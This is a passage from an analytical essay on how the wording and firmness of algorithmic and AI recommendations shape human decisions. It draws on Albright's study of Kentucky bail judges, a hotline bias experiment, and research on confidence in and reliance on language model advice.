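The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the effect may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk level, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing it changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If judges responded to the label in the same way in both periods, they had used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30–40%.

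A defendant with a misdemeanour charge and a risk score of zero is obviously low-risk, so a judge learns almost nothing new from the label "low risk". Release without money bail still rose in these cases, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

### How a recommendation can lower the cost of a mistake

Albright proposes that the recommendation changed what judges stood to lose. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime or misses court, the mistake is public. If the judge sets bail that the defendant cannot pay, nobody finds out whether that person would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge compares two expected costs:

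- **Release without money bail:** the chance of misconduct × the blame for it.
- **Money bail:** the chance that the defendant stays in jail × the cost to the judge of jailing someone.

Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the judge's loss from being blamed for it would be 10 units. Release then has an expected loss of 2. If money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, at a loss to the judge of 3 units, its expected loss is 1.5, so the judge sets bail. Once the law recommends release, the judge can point to the legislature if something goes wrong. If that reduces the loss from blame to 6 units, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2 and release becomes the better choice for the judge, even though the defendant's risk is still 20%.

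The results fit this account, but they mainly show that recommendations don't work only by conveying information. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature, or wanted to avoid giving a reason for an override. Participants in the hotline experiment followed instructions even though nobody would have blamed them for a bad outcome, so protection from blame can't be the only reason instructions influence people.

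Some separate evidence suggests that blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so following the algorithm more closely brought no obvious improvement.

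### Acceptance is not the same as better decisions

Albright measured what judges decided, not what happened to defendants afterwards. According to a less encouraging account published by the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Judges also varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The two accounts can both be right, because defendants who can afford money bail are released either way, so a more lenient first decision does not always reduce the jail population. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports in a summary that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

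The hotline experiment measured decision quality only by whether race or religion affected the choice. Because the researchers assigned identities at random, any such effect was a fault. They did not score whether police or medical help was the right choice for each call, so the experiment can't show whether ignoring the unbiased model's flags led to worse decisions.

### Confidence, order and the number of options

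A language model's wording can vary in more ways than a flag's, most obviously in how certain it sounds. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier controlled experiments in which expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on a model. In others, explanations increased reliance without improving decisions, and citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer.

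An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured people's confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. Confidence was 0.19 to 0.36 points higher when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low, depending on the type of explanation. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, of 0.04 to 0.22 points, so people's confidence followed the system's certainty more closely than its accuracy. These results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the cases with low certainty may also have been harder. They also describe how confident people felt, which is different from whether they accepted the advice.

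*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured acceptance more directly by comparing the plans people submitted with the advice they had received. When people received advice, a quarter of their plans were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% when they received none. People who relied more on the advice also gained more confidence in the AI and in themselves, regardless of how confident they were at the start. Closely copying a good plan is sensible, so the similarity alone does not show that people were careless.

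Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice is one form of cognitive forcing. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, it may reduce excessive reliance, but it takes more effort. In the hotline experiment, the advice appeared together with the call summary, so participants could not commit to a judgement first. A version that asked for a decision before showing the instruction could test whether deciding first protects people from a biased model, and whether it also makes them ignore a good one.

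Offering several options instead of one instruction would also require the person to compare them. That helps only if the options differ in ways that matter and the person can judge between them. The owners of the weaker Kenyan businesses apparently found that judgment difficult. For gains and losses, DeKay's results suggest a simpler precaution, which is to state both. A recommendation can include the 70 of 100 customers a plan will keep and the 30 who will leave.

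### When firm advice is better

Weak wording protects people from bad advice by making all advice less influential, which is a loss when the advice is good. In the hotline experiment, changing an instruction to a flag reduced the unbiased model's influence on clinicians from an odds ratio of 2.74 to 1.57.

Experts' own judgement is not always a good safeguard either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations performed worse than the algorithm when they did so. Most of their overrides were no better than random. A court with such judges would probably do better with a firm recommendation than with a risk level that each judge interprets alone.

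Whether firmer wording helps depends on how often the model is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and firmer wording makes the person follow the model in 15 of those cases instead of five. If the model is right in 70% of the disagreements, the ten extra changes correct about seven mistakes and cause three. If it is right in 30%, they correct about three and cause seven. We can't tell from the model's overall accuracy whether firmer wording will help, because that figure includes cases in which the advice made no difference.

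Firm advice can also correct a decision-maker's incentives. A judge who fears headlines may jail more people than the public would want, and a recommendation to release gives that judge some protection from blame. But a harsh recommendation would give the same protection. Albright quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after an algorithm had rated them high-risk.

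Albright's results also weaken a common defence of automated advice, which is that a person makes the final decision. The company behind the cost-predicting hospital score responded to criticism by saying its recommendation was one of many pieces of information for choosing patients. Kentucky's judges also had other information, but the recommendation still changed their decisions.

Turning a prediction into a recommendation also requires a judgement that isn't part of the prediction. For bail, that judgement is how much risk to accept in order to keep people out of jail. Before the law, Kentucky's judges released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Using the same risk scores, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 to match that level of leniency. It chose scores below 14, which covered 90% of cases.
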